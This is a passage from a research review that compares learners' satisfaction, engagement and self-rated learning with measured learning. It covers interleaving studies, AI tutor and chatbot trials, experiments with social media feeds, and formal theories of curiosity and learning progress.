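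It is odd that these students didn't notice, because they had just taken a test that marked every answer. Kornell and Bjork asked 28 of them how each artist's paintings had appeared. For the blocked artists, they were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. They couldn't link their wrong answers to blocked practice, so they probably judged the two methods by how studying had felt. The Learning Scientists' *Interleaving Improves Learning for All Learners* (2023) describes the same misjudgement in later experiments with painters and fish, in which about 80% of students still favoured blocked practice after the test.

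Mixed practice probably helps because it puts different categories side by side. Seeing a maple next to an oak helps learners tell them apart, which the test requires. Ten maples in a row show what maples have in common, and *Why do learners underutilize interleaving* suggests that learners choose blocks because they are looking for such similarities. In Kornell and Bjork's experiment, mixing also put more time between paintings by the same artist, which leaves some doubt about the cause of the benefit. Their test began 15 seconds after the last painting, so it provides little evidence about lasting memory. *Similarity matters* (2019), a meta-analysis of 59 studies, puts the average advantage of mixed practice at 0.42 SD.

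Misjudgements like these matter more when learners control their own practice, as they do in most apps. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, propose that learners take effort as a sign that a strategy isn't working and choose an easier one.

A platform may not avoid the problem by relying only on its strongest students' judgments. At Harvard, felt learning did track test scores somewhat better among students who had started with more physics knowledge. But in studies by Hu and colleagues (2025), the better learners were the ones who judged their learning poorly, and they tended to be underconfident.

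### Course ratings and satisfaction with chatbots

It is hard to tell whether highly rated teachers produce students who do well later, because students usually choose their teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random and gave everyone in a course the same exams. Professors with higher ratings tended to get better results in their own introductory courses, but their students tended to do worse in the follow-on courses. One possible reason is that some professors prepared students closely for the exam at the expense of deeper understanding. High ratings would then go with better results on an immediate test and worse results on a later one, much as high confidence did in the rereading experiment.

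Smaller studies also find that ratings can miss differences in learning. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two statistics workshops. In the active workshop, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, while in the other they heard about the experiment and used ready-made data. Among the 39 students who completed the questionnaire, those in the active workshop knew more and felt more confident than those in the other, but they weren't more satisfied.

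How a teacher runs a class also affects how much students think they have learned. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77% of students in lecture-style classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of group activity. As the title indicates, how well instructors guided the activities accounted for part of the gap. A low rating may therefore reflect poor guidance as well as effort, and designers can improve the guidance.

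Researchers who build tutors from language models still mostly evaluate them by asking students. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten recent papers that tested such systems with real students and found that nine relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning. They instead built six automated measures of how students behave, including estimates of how much a student's messages explore ideas rather than ask for answers and how often the student dismisses hints.

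In 100 conversations where students learning to write in English rated ChatGPT's replies, none of the measures tested correlated with satisfaction more strongly than 0.12 in either direction. The correlation for exploring ideas was −0.02. Students were about equally satisfied whether they were trying to understand something or just collecting an answer.

A sample of 100 conversations could easily miss a true correlation of 0.15. The larger problem is that the measures describe the student's side of the conversation, and Kobler and colleagues set the weights from their own teaching experience, with no test results to check them against. A student who demands the answer and then studies it carefully may learn a lot. So the analysis is good evidence that you can't tell from satisfaction whether students use a tutor as its designers intended, but it doesn't show that satisfied students learn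 less.

The paper's main data, 500 conversations from university courses, also suggest that engagement can mislead. Two chatbots served the same biochemistry students at different points in one course. The first asked guiding questions but gave the answer when pressed, and its conversations averaged 9 messages. The second withheld answers until students showed that they understood, and its conversations averaged 14.5 messages. Judged by message count, the second chatbot would look more engaging, but students resisted its hints twice as much (0.33 against 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of the extra messages probably came from students trying to get around it. The students were also closer to their final exams when they used the second chatbot, which may have made them less patient.

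### When difficulty does not help

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Kornell and Bjork created a task where mixing fails. They gave 20 students word puzzles, such as finding the one word that goes before "cracker", "truck" and "arm" (the answer is "fire"). Students later remembered 34% of the answers when the clues for each puzzle appeared together, but only 22% when clues from different puzzles were mixed, which made the puzzles almost impossible to solve.

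The same limit appears with more ordinary material. In the experiments with painters and fish, mixing made no difference when the task was too hard or too easy. The Learning Scientists' *The Benefits of Combining Collaborative Learning and Interleaved Practice* describes a study of complex physics practice in which mixed practice beat blocked practice only among students who worked in pairs, both straight afterwards and eight weeks later. Perhaps a partner can supply the step that a student working alone would lack.

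Roediger and Karpicke suspected that recall practice works best when people remember most of the material. Their students could already reproduce about 70% of the passage at their first attempt. Someone who remembers only a tenth of a lecture on thermodynamics, and gets no feedback, has very little to practise and would learn more by rereading the notes.

A designer can't treat complaints about difficulty as proof that a lesson is working, because sometimes the lesson is too hard. Ratings alone can't distinguish a student who is struggling productively from one who is lost, but a record of whether the student eventually solves the problems can help.

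### When learners like what works

In other studies, learners have preferred the method that taught them more. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) ran a close copy of the Harvard experiment with 146 second-year medical students. It used a crossover design, 12-question tests and nearly the same survey, with one session on high blood pressure and another on reading electrocardiograms. After the active session, students scored 0.27 SD higher on the test and also rated their own learning 0.56 SD higher. The test benefit was mostly among students with weaker grades from the year before.

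The medical students' result may differ from Harvard's because their activity was easier. They discussed each multiple-choice question for a minute or two before hearing the answer, while the physics students worked through problems they didn't at first know how to solve. Another possible explanation is that the medical students had spent part of the previous year learning in teams. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but both suggest that students can come to like active work if it is manageable and familiar. *Can active learning techniques simultaneously develop students' hard and soft skills?* cites other studies, some in which grades and perceived learning rose together and some in which they diverged.

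Two studies from 2026 found that learners liked AI help and did at least as well with it. One of them, *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 197 online learners to one of two kinds of feedback on practice questions about designing teaching materials. One group got fixed comments written by teachers and a link to a full set of slides. The other got AI comments on their own answers, the most relevant slide and optional narration. The AI group was more satisfied (4.46 against 4.19 out of 5) and reported less mental effort (6.17 against 7.22 out of 10). The two groups' final scores didn't differ significantly after adjustment for a first test.

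The word "equivalent" in the title is too strong, because a comparison of groups of around 100 would often miss a difference of 0.2 SD. The final test also came in the same hour-long session and repeated the questions from the first test. Still, the lower effort isn't necessarily a bad sign. Searching through slides for the right page takes effort but teaches nothing about the subject. A good tutor should remove that effort and keep the effort of solving the problem.

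Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested unassisted performance after a longer period of study. They recruited 179 students, most of them engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. Those who finished then took an exam with a one-page sheet of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. However, 9 people dropped out of the ChatGPT group and 20 dropped out of the other, so the groups that took the exam may not have been fully comparable.

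When asked how they liked to learn, 69% of the students chose language models, 67% YouTube tutorials and 64% lectures. Preference therefore matched results for the group as a whole, unlike in a Turkish trial where pupils who had practised with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it. Preference was a weaker guide for individuals. Students who were good at writing prompts and checking the answers gained most from ChatGPT, but the correlation between this skill and preferring language models was only 0.26.

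Beginners in the ChatGPT group also did better when given a list of topics and a suggested order, averaging 45% against 38% without one, although the evidence for this gain was weak. A required extra hour of study each day made no difference. Beginners may have needed to know what to ask about more than they needed extra practice.

### What a designer can infer from a rating

Harvard's lectures and the medical school's group sessions raised students' feeling of learning by the same amount, but students learned less from the lectures and more from the group sessions. A company that measured only that feeling could not tell whether its users had learned more or less.

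Ratings are least trustworthy for comparing two versions of a lesson when one leaves more of the thinking to the learner. If a tutor that gives hints gets 4.1 stars and a tutor that gives answers gets 4.6, the gap may mean only that students prefer to be given answers. The risk of mistaking this preference for learning is greater when developers use thumbs-up ratings as a training reward.

Ratings are more useful for finding faults. Learners can report that a video has no sound, that a hint contradicts the textbook or that they couldn't find the right slide, and they are usually the first to know. Specific questions help, since answers to "Was any step unclear?" can show a designer what to fix, while a star rating mixes clarity with effort, mood and the grade the student expects. Satisfaction may also help predict who will come back. A tutor can't teach people who have left, so satisfaction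 is worth tracking alongside learning and investigating when it falls.

An app can test learners' forecasts of their own performance. It could ask, "How many of these five questions will you get right next Tuesday?" and then set the questions on Tuesday. It could also show each person their results by method of practice, which Kornell and Bjork's students never saw. Someone who scores two out of five after rereading and four out of five after recall practice may start to choose recall practice. Even if they don't, the company can use Tuesday's scores instead of the forecast.

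## Trials that recorded both engagement and learning

A trial that records both engagement and learning can show whether a change to the software moves them in the same direction. Researchers have run such trials on learning apps, AI tutors and social media feeds, and have found nearly every combination of effects on engagement and learning.

### Where engagement and learning part

NamazApp is a mobile app that teaches beginners to perform Muslim prayer. In *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025) used the app to compare three ways of choosing what a learner sees next. They first broke the app's goal, praying correctly, into smaller skills, such as the ritual washing before prayer. A language model then matched each skill to the quizzes that test it, and the app's team corrected the matches.

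For two weeks, software randomly assigned about 5,750 learners to three groups. One group got lessons in a fixed order chosen by the team. Another got recommendations from collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar histories liked. The third got recommendations based on which lessons teach which skills.

| Method | Sessions per learner | Recommendations clicked | Mastery score |
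|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.39 |
| Fixed order | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.46 |
| Skill-based | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.42 |

Learners with collaborative filtering had the most sessions but the lowest mastery, 16% below the fixed-order group. Click rates, a common measure of a recommender's quality, were almost identical across the groups. But engagement and learning didn't always conflict. The fixed order produced more sessions and higher mastery than the skill-based recommendations, so a company using the skill-based method could have improved both by switching.

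For each skill, the mastery score takes the learner's best result on any matching quiz, so someone who scores 60% and then 90% gets 90%. A skill that the learner never attempts counts as zero. The fixed order may therefore have done well partly because it led more people to take the quizzes, rather than because they understood more. Askarbekuly and colleagues also ran no significance tests and didn't test anyone later. Their result is a good reason to check whether collaborative filtering teaches less, but it doesn't establish that it does.

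Extra use may help learning more when using the app means practising the skill. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes a trial with 7,750 users of an English-learning app for children in India. Collaborative filtering raised engagement by 14% across the app, and children completed more difficult stories. A child who reads more stories is practising reading, whereas someone can open a prayer app six times without attempting a quiz. Bailey mentions no reading test, so the size of any benefit is unclear.

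The gap was wider in a trial that Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and colleagues published in 2025. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in 50 classes at a Turkish high school, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a review of the experiment. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher first reviewed a topic. Pupils then practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints instead of answers, or textbooks and notes, depending on their class. Finally, they took an exam without help.

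Live in the Future reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than with textbooks, and 127% higher with the hint-giving tutor. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. Practice scores measure assisted performance, so a company that relied on them would have ranked textbooks last, even though the textbook group did better on the exam than the chatbot group.

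The pupils' own judgements were also not a reliable guide to how much they had learned. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the chatbot group felt they had learned as much as their classmates. The tutor group thought they had done significantly better than the others, although their exam results were no higher.

Each exam came in the same session as the practice, so the trial can't show how long the harm lasts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people performed worse once they had to work alone. They also gave up more readily, particularly if they had used the AI to get direct answers. This dependence could increase return visits, because someone who gives up without a tool has a reason to reopen it.

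### When learners choose their own help

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed learners for longer in a 2025 study of chess training. Their 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and trained at home for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that all had already trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger.

Everyone used the same app and played against a chess engine set to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes how the app helped players. At critical moments, the app told them that an excellent move was available, without revealing it. If they missed the move, the app showed it afterwards and explained why it mattered. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

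In a trial described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning*, players who had a button for AI help improved by 30%, while players without the button improved by 64%. The difference persisted in tests several weeks after training ended. Players used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three or four moves.

In this trial, engagement signals moved in opposite directions. Requests for help rose over the 12 weeks, but players with the help button completed fewer training games than the others and reported feeling less engaged. The button would have looked increasingly successful if the company had judged it by how often people pressed it, but the number of completed games would have been a better guide to learning.

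INSEAD Knowledge's *How demand AI assistance undermines learning* reports that the chess players kept increasing their use of the help button even though they knew they were relying on it too much. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. Skilled players overused it too. People who played chess for its own sake were somewhat more restrained but still asked for too much help.

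The harm was concentrated in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. This fits the idea of desirable difficulty, since a player loses little by skipping a puzzle that is trivial or hopeless. Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting requests per session, but the trial tested neither. It also had no group without AI help, so it measured the effect of adding the button, and the automatic tips may well have been useful.

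Unrestricted access to help doesn't always reduce learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students who used a textbook to prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first.

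The results probably differ partly because the tools gave different kinds of help. The chess button made the decision that the player was supposed to practise. A student who asks a tutor to explain a paragraph still has to understand the explanation and remember it for the exam. The exam's rewards may also have discouraged students from taking shortcuts. These explanations suggest that designers should worry more about tools that complete the exercise than about access to help in general.

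### A fall in both at Maryland

Engagement and grades both seemed to fall in a University of Maryland trial of a chatbot that the university had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot drew its answers from materials that each instructor selected. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports the trial, which ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost wanted a trial before offering the chatbot to all 40,000 students, and the researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add it to their classes.

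In the clearest comparison, between sections of the same course, students with access to the chatbot got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. They also viewed fewer pages on the course website (−0.37 SD), were active on it on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and took less part in its discussions, assignments and quizzes (−0.90 SD). Across all courses, including those compared only with similar courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 SD, but the evidence was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students (those whose parents didn't go to university).

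Some of the drop in activity could be harmless. A student who asks the chatbot when an essay is due doesn't need to open the course page. But such questions can't easily explain why students submitted fewer assignments or took fewer quizzes.

It is hard to see how the chatbot could have caused such large effects when so few students used it. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses.

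A short calculation shows the problem. If the chatbot affected only the students who used it, and 15% of students in the matched sections did so, then

effect on each user = effect of access / share who used it = −0.37 / 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

A fall of 2.5 SD, in many cases after one conversation, would take an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of 6 SD, which is not believable.

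So either the chatbot affected students who never opened it, or something else produced the gap. Liu and colleagues point to the wider AI environment. For example, students might have taken the arrival of an official chatbot as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. But students in the comparison group could use ChatGPT too, so the announcement would have had to change behaviour a great deal to explain the gap.

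Differences between instructors seem a more likely cause. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could lower the average grade by chance, and a few who set frequent online quizzes could raise participation. Final grades are especially vulnerable because instructors may mark to different standards, and a common exam would have removed much of the doubt.

The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring itself. The chatbot gave answers directly by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

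Jennifer King Rice, Maryland's provost and one of the paper's authors, told Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study." *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release. That is reasonable because the trial gives no sign of a benefit, even if the harm turns out to be due to who happened to teach which class.

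### Better exam results without more engagement

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors built themselves, instead of giving everyone the same one. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. Each instructor proposed a tool, and the researchers then randomly chose which classes would introduce it immediately and which would wait at least a term.

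In 19 classes, the instructors built coaching agents that asked students questions, and in 18 they built tutors for practice and exam preparation. Other classes had simulations, or role-play in which students had to interview AI characters. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could see the answer.

Li and colleagues compared each class with earlier years of the same course under the same instructor. In an invented example, the average exam mark rises from 70 to 74 in a class with AI and from 68 to 69 in a class without it, so the estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 marks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of strict marking and other lasting differences between instructors, which remained in Maryland's comparison of final grades.

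The AI tools raised exam scores by 0.32 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. When the researchers counted each class once instead of each student, the effect was 0.26 SD. Students took the exams in person under supervision, so they couldn't use AI.

Engagement and satisfaction showed no clear change. The estimates were −0.07 SD for engagement and −0.11 SD for course evaluations, but the interval for engagement, from −0.35 to 0.20, includes both a substantial fall and a modest rise. Instructors also measured engagement in different ways, some by attendance and others by completed homework or time on the course website. The safest conclusion is that exam scores improved without any large increase in engagement.

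Among students who answered a survey, 16 times as many said the AI tools had improved their experience as said they had made it worse. Yet classes with AI didn't get better course evaluations than classes without it, which a software company would have missed if it had surveyed only its own users.

There are some reasons for caution about the exam gains. Li and colleagues excluded ten class-terms (one class in one term) because students could have used AI in the assessments. This was sensible, but they hadn't planned it before the trial, and exclusions added later can accidentally favour one result. Their main analysis also departed from intention to treat by dropping two classes whose instructors hadn't properly introduced their tools, though an analysis that kept those classes gave similar results.

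Instructors also knew whether their classes had AI. They could have raised scores without teaching much more by setting a slightly easier exam that term or building a tool that rehearsed exam-style questions. When asked what they valued about the tools, students most often named practice and exam preparation.

Li and colleagues credit the gains to letting instructors design the tools. They may be right, but no class in the trial received a centrally designed tool for comparison. The trial was also too small to show which of the many designs worked. The contrast with Maryland is only suggestive, because the two trials also differed in subjects, outcomes and methods.

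At UMass Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas and colleagues taught two sections of the same antitrust economics course. They encouraged 29 students in one section to use AI with guidance, and barred the 28 in the other from using it. Students in the AI section were more engaged and more confident, but exam scores and final grades didn't measurably differ. With so few students, the comparison would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.7 SD, so it can't rule out a useful gain.

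### Too little use to learn from

A tutoring company still can't ignore engagement, because a tutor can't teach pupils who don't use it, and low use is common in schools. Barshay describes a rule of thumb, known as the "five-percent problem", that only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was configured to coach pupils without giving them answers. The difficulty was getting pupils to talk to it.

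Khanmigo was available throughout, and 96% of pupils tried it. But the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, so pupils rarely had a conversation with it about mathematics.

Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, similar to the gain when pupils practise on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 SD. The trial is therefore better evidence for the practice program than for Khanmigo, which most pupils ignored when they got stuck.

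Pupils used the software even less in two trials from Stanford. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI reading tutor in two school districts, with 174 pupils in District A and 181 in District B. Schools were supposed to provide at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Pupils were randomly assigned to work alone or in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. The helpers were after-school program staff in District A and older pupils in District B.

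Among the pupils working alone, 61% in District A and 53% in District B ever used the software. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, far below the 30 minutes that the provider considers necessary for pupils to start benefiting. In weeks when pupils logged in, they used it for 13 and 26 minutes, so the low averages came mainly from weeks when they didn't use it at all. Those who used it tended to be stronger readers already.

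The helpers raised use by about 1 minute a week in District A and 4.4 in District B, even though they spent part of each session talking with the pupils. Pupils with a helper also read 71% more stories in District A and 80% more in District B, but the extra time over the whole trial came to only about 22 and 98 minutes, respectively.

Reading scores didn't improve. The estimated effects were slightly negative, but could easily be due to chance. Trials of this size would usually miss gains below about 0.3 or 0.4 SD, and there was little reason to expect a gain from so little extra practice. The trials show that a person can get children to use a tutor more, but not whether the tutor improves reading for children who use it enough.

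A tool that teachers build into their assignments may reach more pupils. Barshay reports that half of 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that uses problems chosen by teachers. Those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the more frequent users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Only 6% of pupils spent half an hour a week on it.

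A minimum amount of use is therefore a sensible target for a tutoring company. Above that minimum, more time may help or have no effect, depending on how pupils use it. In an encouraging trial in Taipei, which Bailey also describes, pupils spent more time on task and scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam.

### Feeds that aim for accuracy or less hostility

Researchers have tested social media feeds against other goals, including accurate beliefs. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024; another version published in 2026) built a small imitation of a platform. After 497 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics, another 995 people stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after seeing a feed of three arguments on each topic.

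Software randomly gave each person one of five feeds:

- a random selection
- the posts with the most votes, whether up or down
- the posts with the most upvotes from the person's own political side, which resembles a personalised engagement feed
- posts with balanced support from liberals and conservatives, an approach called bridging
- an "intelligence" feed, which showed liberals posts that conservatives had upvoted and liberals had skipped, and did the reverse for conservatives

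The intelligence feed is meant to show people good arguments that their own side overlooks. The researchers tested it with three predictions whose outcomes nobody yet knew, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. It was the hottest, so someone who raised their forecast from 50 to 60 reduced their squared error from 2,500 (50²) to 1,600 (40²).

Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each feed and compared how much their accuracy improved. The table shows how often a group from the intelligence feed improved more than a group from another feed, averaged over the three questions. 50% means no difference.

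| Compared with | Average belief of the group | Beliefs of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Most votes overall | 17% | 25% |

The intelligence feed did better than three of the others but clearly worse than the simplest kind of engagement ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, a summary of the 2026 version, quotes Burton saying that the intelligence feed improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 results, the only kind of engagement ranking it outperformed was the personalised one.

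Of the two engagement feeds, the personalised one showed people what their own side had approved. The other also counted downvotes, so it could include arguments that the reader's side disliked, which may be why it did better. People found this second feed less civil and more emotional than any other. They rated the personalised feed the most insightful and gave it the most upvotes, yet it left them with the least accurate beliefs.

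Three predictions are a weak basis for choosing an algorithm. A feed that made people worry about the climate would have looked accurate in July 2023, whatever the quality of its arguments. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the support for the intelligence feed as partial and the effects as highly topic-specific. The experiment measured beliefs immediately after people read the posts, so it provides no evidence about lasting knowledge.

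A much larger trial changed real feeds for six months during and after the 2024 US presidential election campaign. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. Participants either kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives, which a browser extension created by rearranging, removing or adding posts. Two promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or appealed to both parties. The fifth added news from 95 reputable sources.

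Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility towards the opposing party by about 0.03 SD. Time on X rose by 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds and time on Reddit by 12. The paper's subtitle claim of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement" therefore holds for X but only roughly for the other two. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

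The trial found no effect on how much people knew about the news. The main result combines all five alternatives, but only the one that added news was designed to raise knowledge, so the average could hide a small gain among its 1,444 users. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and a general survey can miss facts that only some users came across.

Still, the null result suggests that adding good articles to a feed may not make it educational. The feed with extra news produced the largest estimated fall in hostility, 0.044 SD, so the stories probably had some effect on readers. They may have changed how people felt about their opponents without teaching them many facts.

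### The trials side by side

The table can't show how often engagement and learning diverge in general, because researchers tend to test designs they expect to be interesting. The sizes of the learning effects aren't directly comparable either, since the tests range from in-app quizzes to supervised exams. Only the chess trial tested learners again weeks after training ended.

| Trial | What changed | Engagement or assisted performance | Learning |
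|---|---|---|---|
| Askarbekuly and colleagues | Collaborative filtering instead of a fixed order | 9% more sessions | Mastery score 16% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 chatbot instead of textbooks | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani | Button that reveals the best chess move | More requests for help, fewer completed games | 30% improvement instead of 64% |
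| Liu and colleagues | Access to a university chatbot | Online participation down 0.90 SD | Grades down 0.37 SD, cause doubtful |
| Li and colleagues | AI tools designed by instructors | No clear change | Exam scores up 0.32 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | Up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Robinson and colleagues | Human helper alongside an AI reading tutor | Up 1 and 4.4 minutes a week | No detectable gain |
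| Burton and colleagues | Intelligence feed instead of personalised engagement feed | Fewer upvotes | Individual beliefs more accurate in 72% of comparisons |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative social media feeds | Slightly more time on X, slightly less on Facebook and Reddit | No detectable change in news knowledge |

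## Curiosity as a signal for choosing content

Curiosity looks like a promising signal for predicting which lessons people will open. People seek out answers they are curious about, and in several experiments they also remembered those answers better. A feed could rank items by how curious it estimates each would make a user. Whether this would teach anyone depends partly on what makes people curious, and psychologists have several theories about that.

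### Three theories of curiosity

In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when someone notices an information gap, the difference between what they know and what they want to know. Noticing a gap requires some knowledge, so a person who has never watched football doesn't wonder about exceptions to the offside rule.

Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, compare seven theories of curiosity. They give a later mathematical version of Loewenstein's idea, which is roughly

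curiosity ∝ w × H

where H is the person's uncertainty about the answer and w is how much attention the question gets from them. Take the question "Which is the hottest planet in the solar system?" Someone with no idea has eight equally likely answers, which is 3 bits of uncertainty (it would take three yes-or-no questions to settle the matter). Someone torn between Venus and Mercury has 1 bit, and someone sure of the answer has none. Suppose that w is 0.1 for the first person, who barely cares, and 0.8 for the second. Their curiosity is then 0.3 and 0.8, so the person who half knows the answer is the most curious.

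A simpler theory is that people prefer intermediate uncertainty. In trivia experiments, they tend to be most curious when they are moderately confident that they know the answer. The exact peak depends on the model. Ten and colleagues discuss one formula that puts it at 63% confidence and another that puts it at 50%.

This theory is easy to build into software, but it has a flaw known as the noisy TV problem. If a screen switches at random between black and white, a viewer who tries to predict the next colour will be right about half the time, however long they watch. Software that selects content for intermediate accuracy would keep showing them that screen indefinitely.

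The third theory avoids this trap by looking at change. It holds that people are drawn to activities at which they are improving, and it comes from robotics, where researchers wanted machines that could decide for themselves what to practise. The basic formula is

learning progress = recent accuracy − earlier accuracy

Suppose a student has answered 40 questions on each of three topics, and the software compares the first 20 answers in each topic with the last 20.

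| Activity | Earlier accuracy | Recent accuracy | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding small numbers | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Adding fractions | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Solving integrals | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

A rule based on learning progress would choose fractions over adding small numbers, which the student has already mastered, and over integrals, for which the student probably lacks the algebra. A rule that selected the topic with the most mistakes would choose integrals. A rule that selected for intermediate accuracy would choose fractions, like the first, but it would choose guessing coin tosses if that were an option, because the student's accuracy would stay at 50%.

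Ten and colleagues argue that the theories are more compatible than they look, because people often learn fastest when their uncertainty is intermediate. That holds for skills that people pick up slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. When people learn fastest at the start, they make the most progress on whatever is newest to them. A designer therefore can't assume that material of medium difficulty is always best.

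### Whether falling accuracy should count

Suppose the same student learned percentages last month and has since slipped from 90% to 70%. The formula gives −20 points, which would steer the student away from percentages. A 2024 review led by the psychologist Francesco Poli uses a similar formula, in which growing errors make a topic less attractive. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) object that a learner who is forgetting something should go back to it. They would ignore the minus sign and count the drop as 20 points of progress.

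Chartouny and colleagues base their case partly on machine learning, where the absolute version helps programs detect that a task has changed or that they have begun to forget it. They also cite experiments on people. In one, participants tried new responses 5% of the time while a task was stable and 40% of the time shortly after it changed. In another, on arithmetic, the absolute version explained people's behaviour better than the signed one. They accept that researchers still need to compare the different formulas on the same task.

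The absolute value makes sense when software is choosing what a student should practise next, because the software should respond to the slip in percentages. If the same number is used to reward the software for its teaching, it has to keep its sign. Otherwise the software could be rewarded as much for confusing students as for helping them.

The absolute version is also more sensitive to chance. With 20 guesses in each half, a student guessing coin tosses would show an average absolute change of about 13 percentage points, even though there is nothing to learn. With 100 guesses in each half, the average falls to about 6. Ten and colleagues point out that comparing longer stretches gives steadier estimates but takes more of the learner's time.

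### What people choose when nobody tells them

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people follow their own progress. 382 adults played an online game with four families of monsters. Players chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. Tastes in three of the families followed rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them. After compulsory practice, players made 250 guesses about whichever families they chose.

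A randomly chosen group of 196 players was told to learn about all the families and knew a test was coming. They made 37% of their guesses on the random family, more than on any other. The remaining 186 had no goal and favoured the easiest family. Even without a goal, 52 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those preparing for a test.

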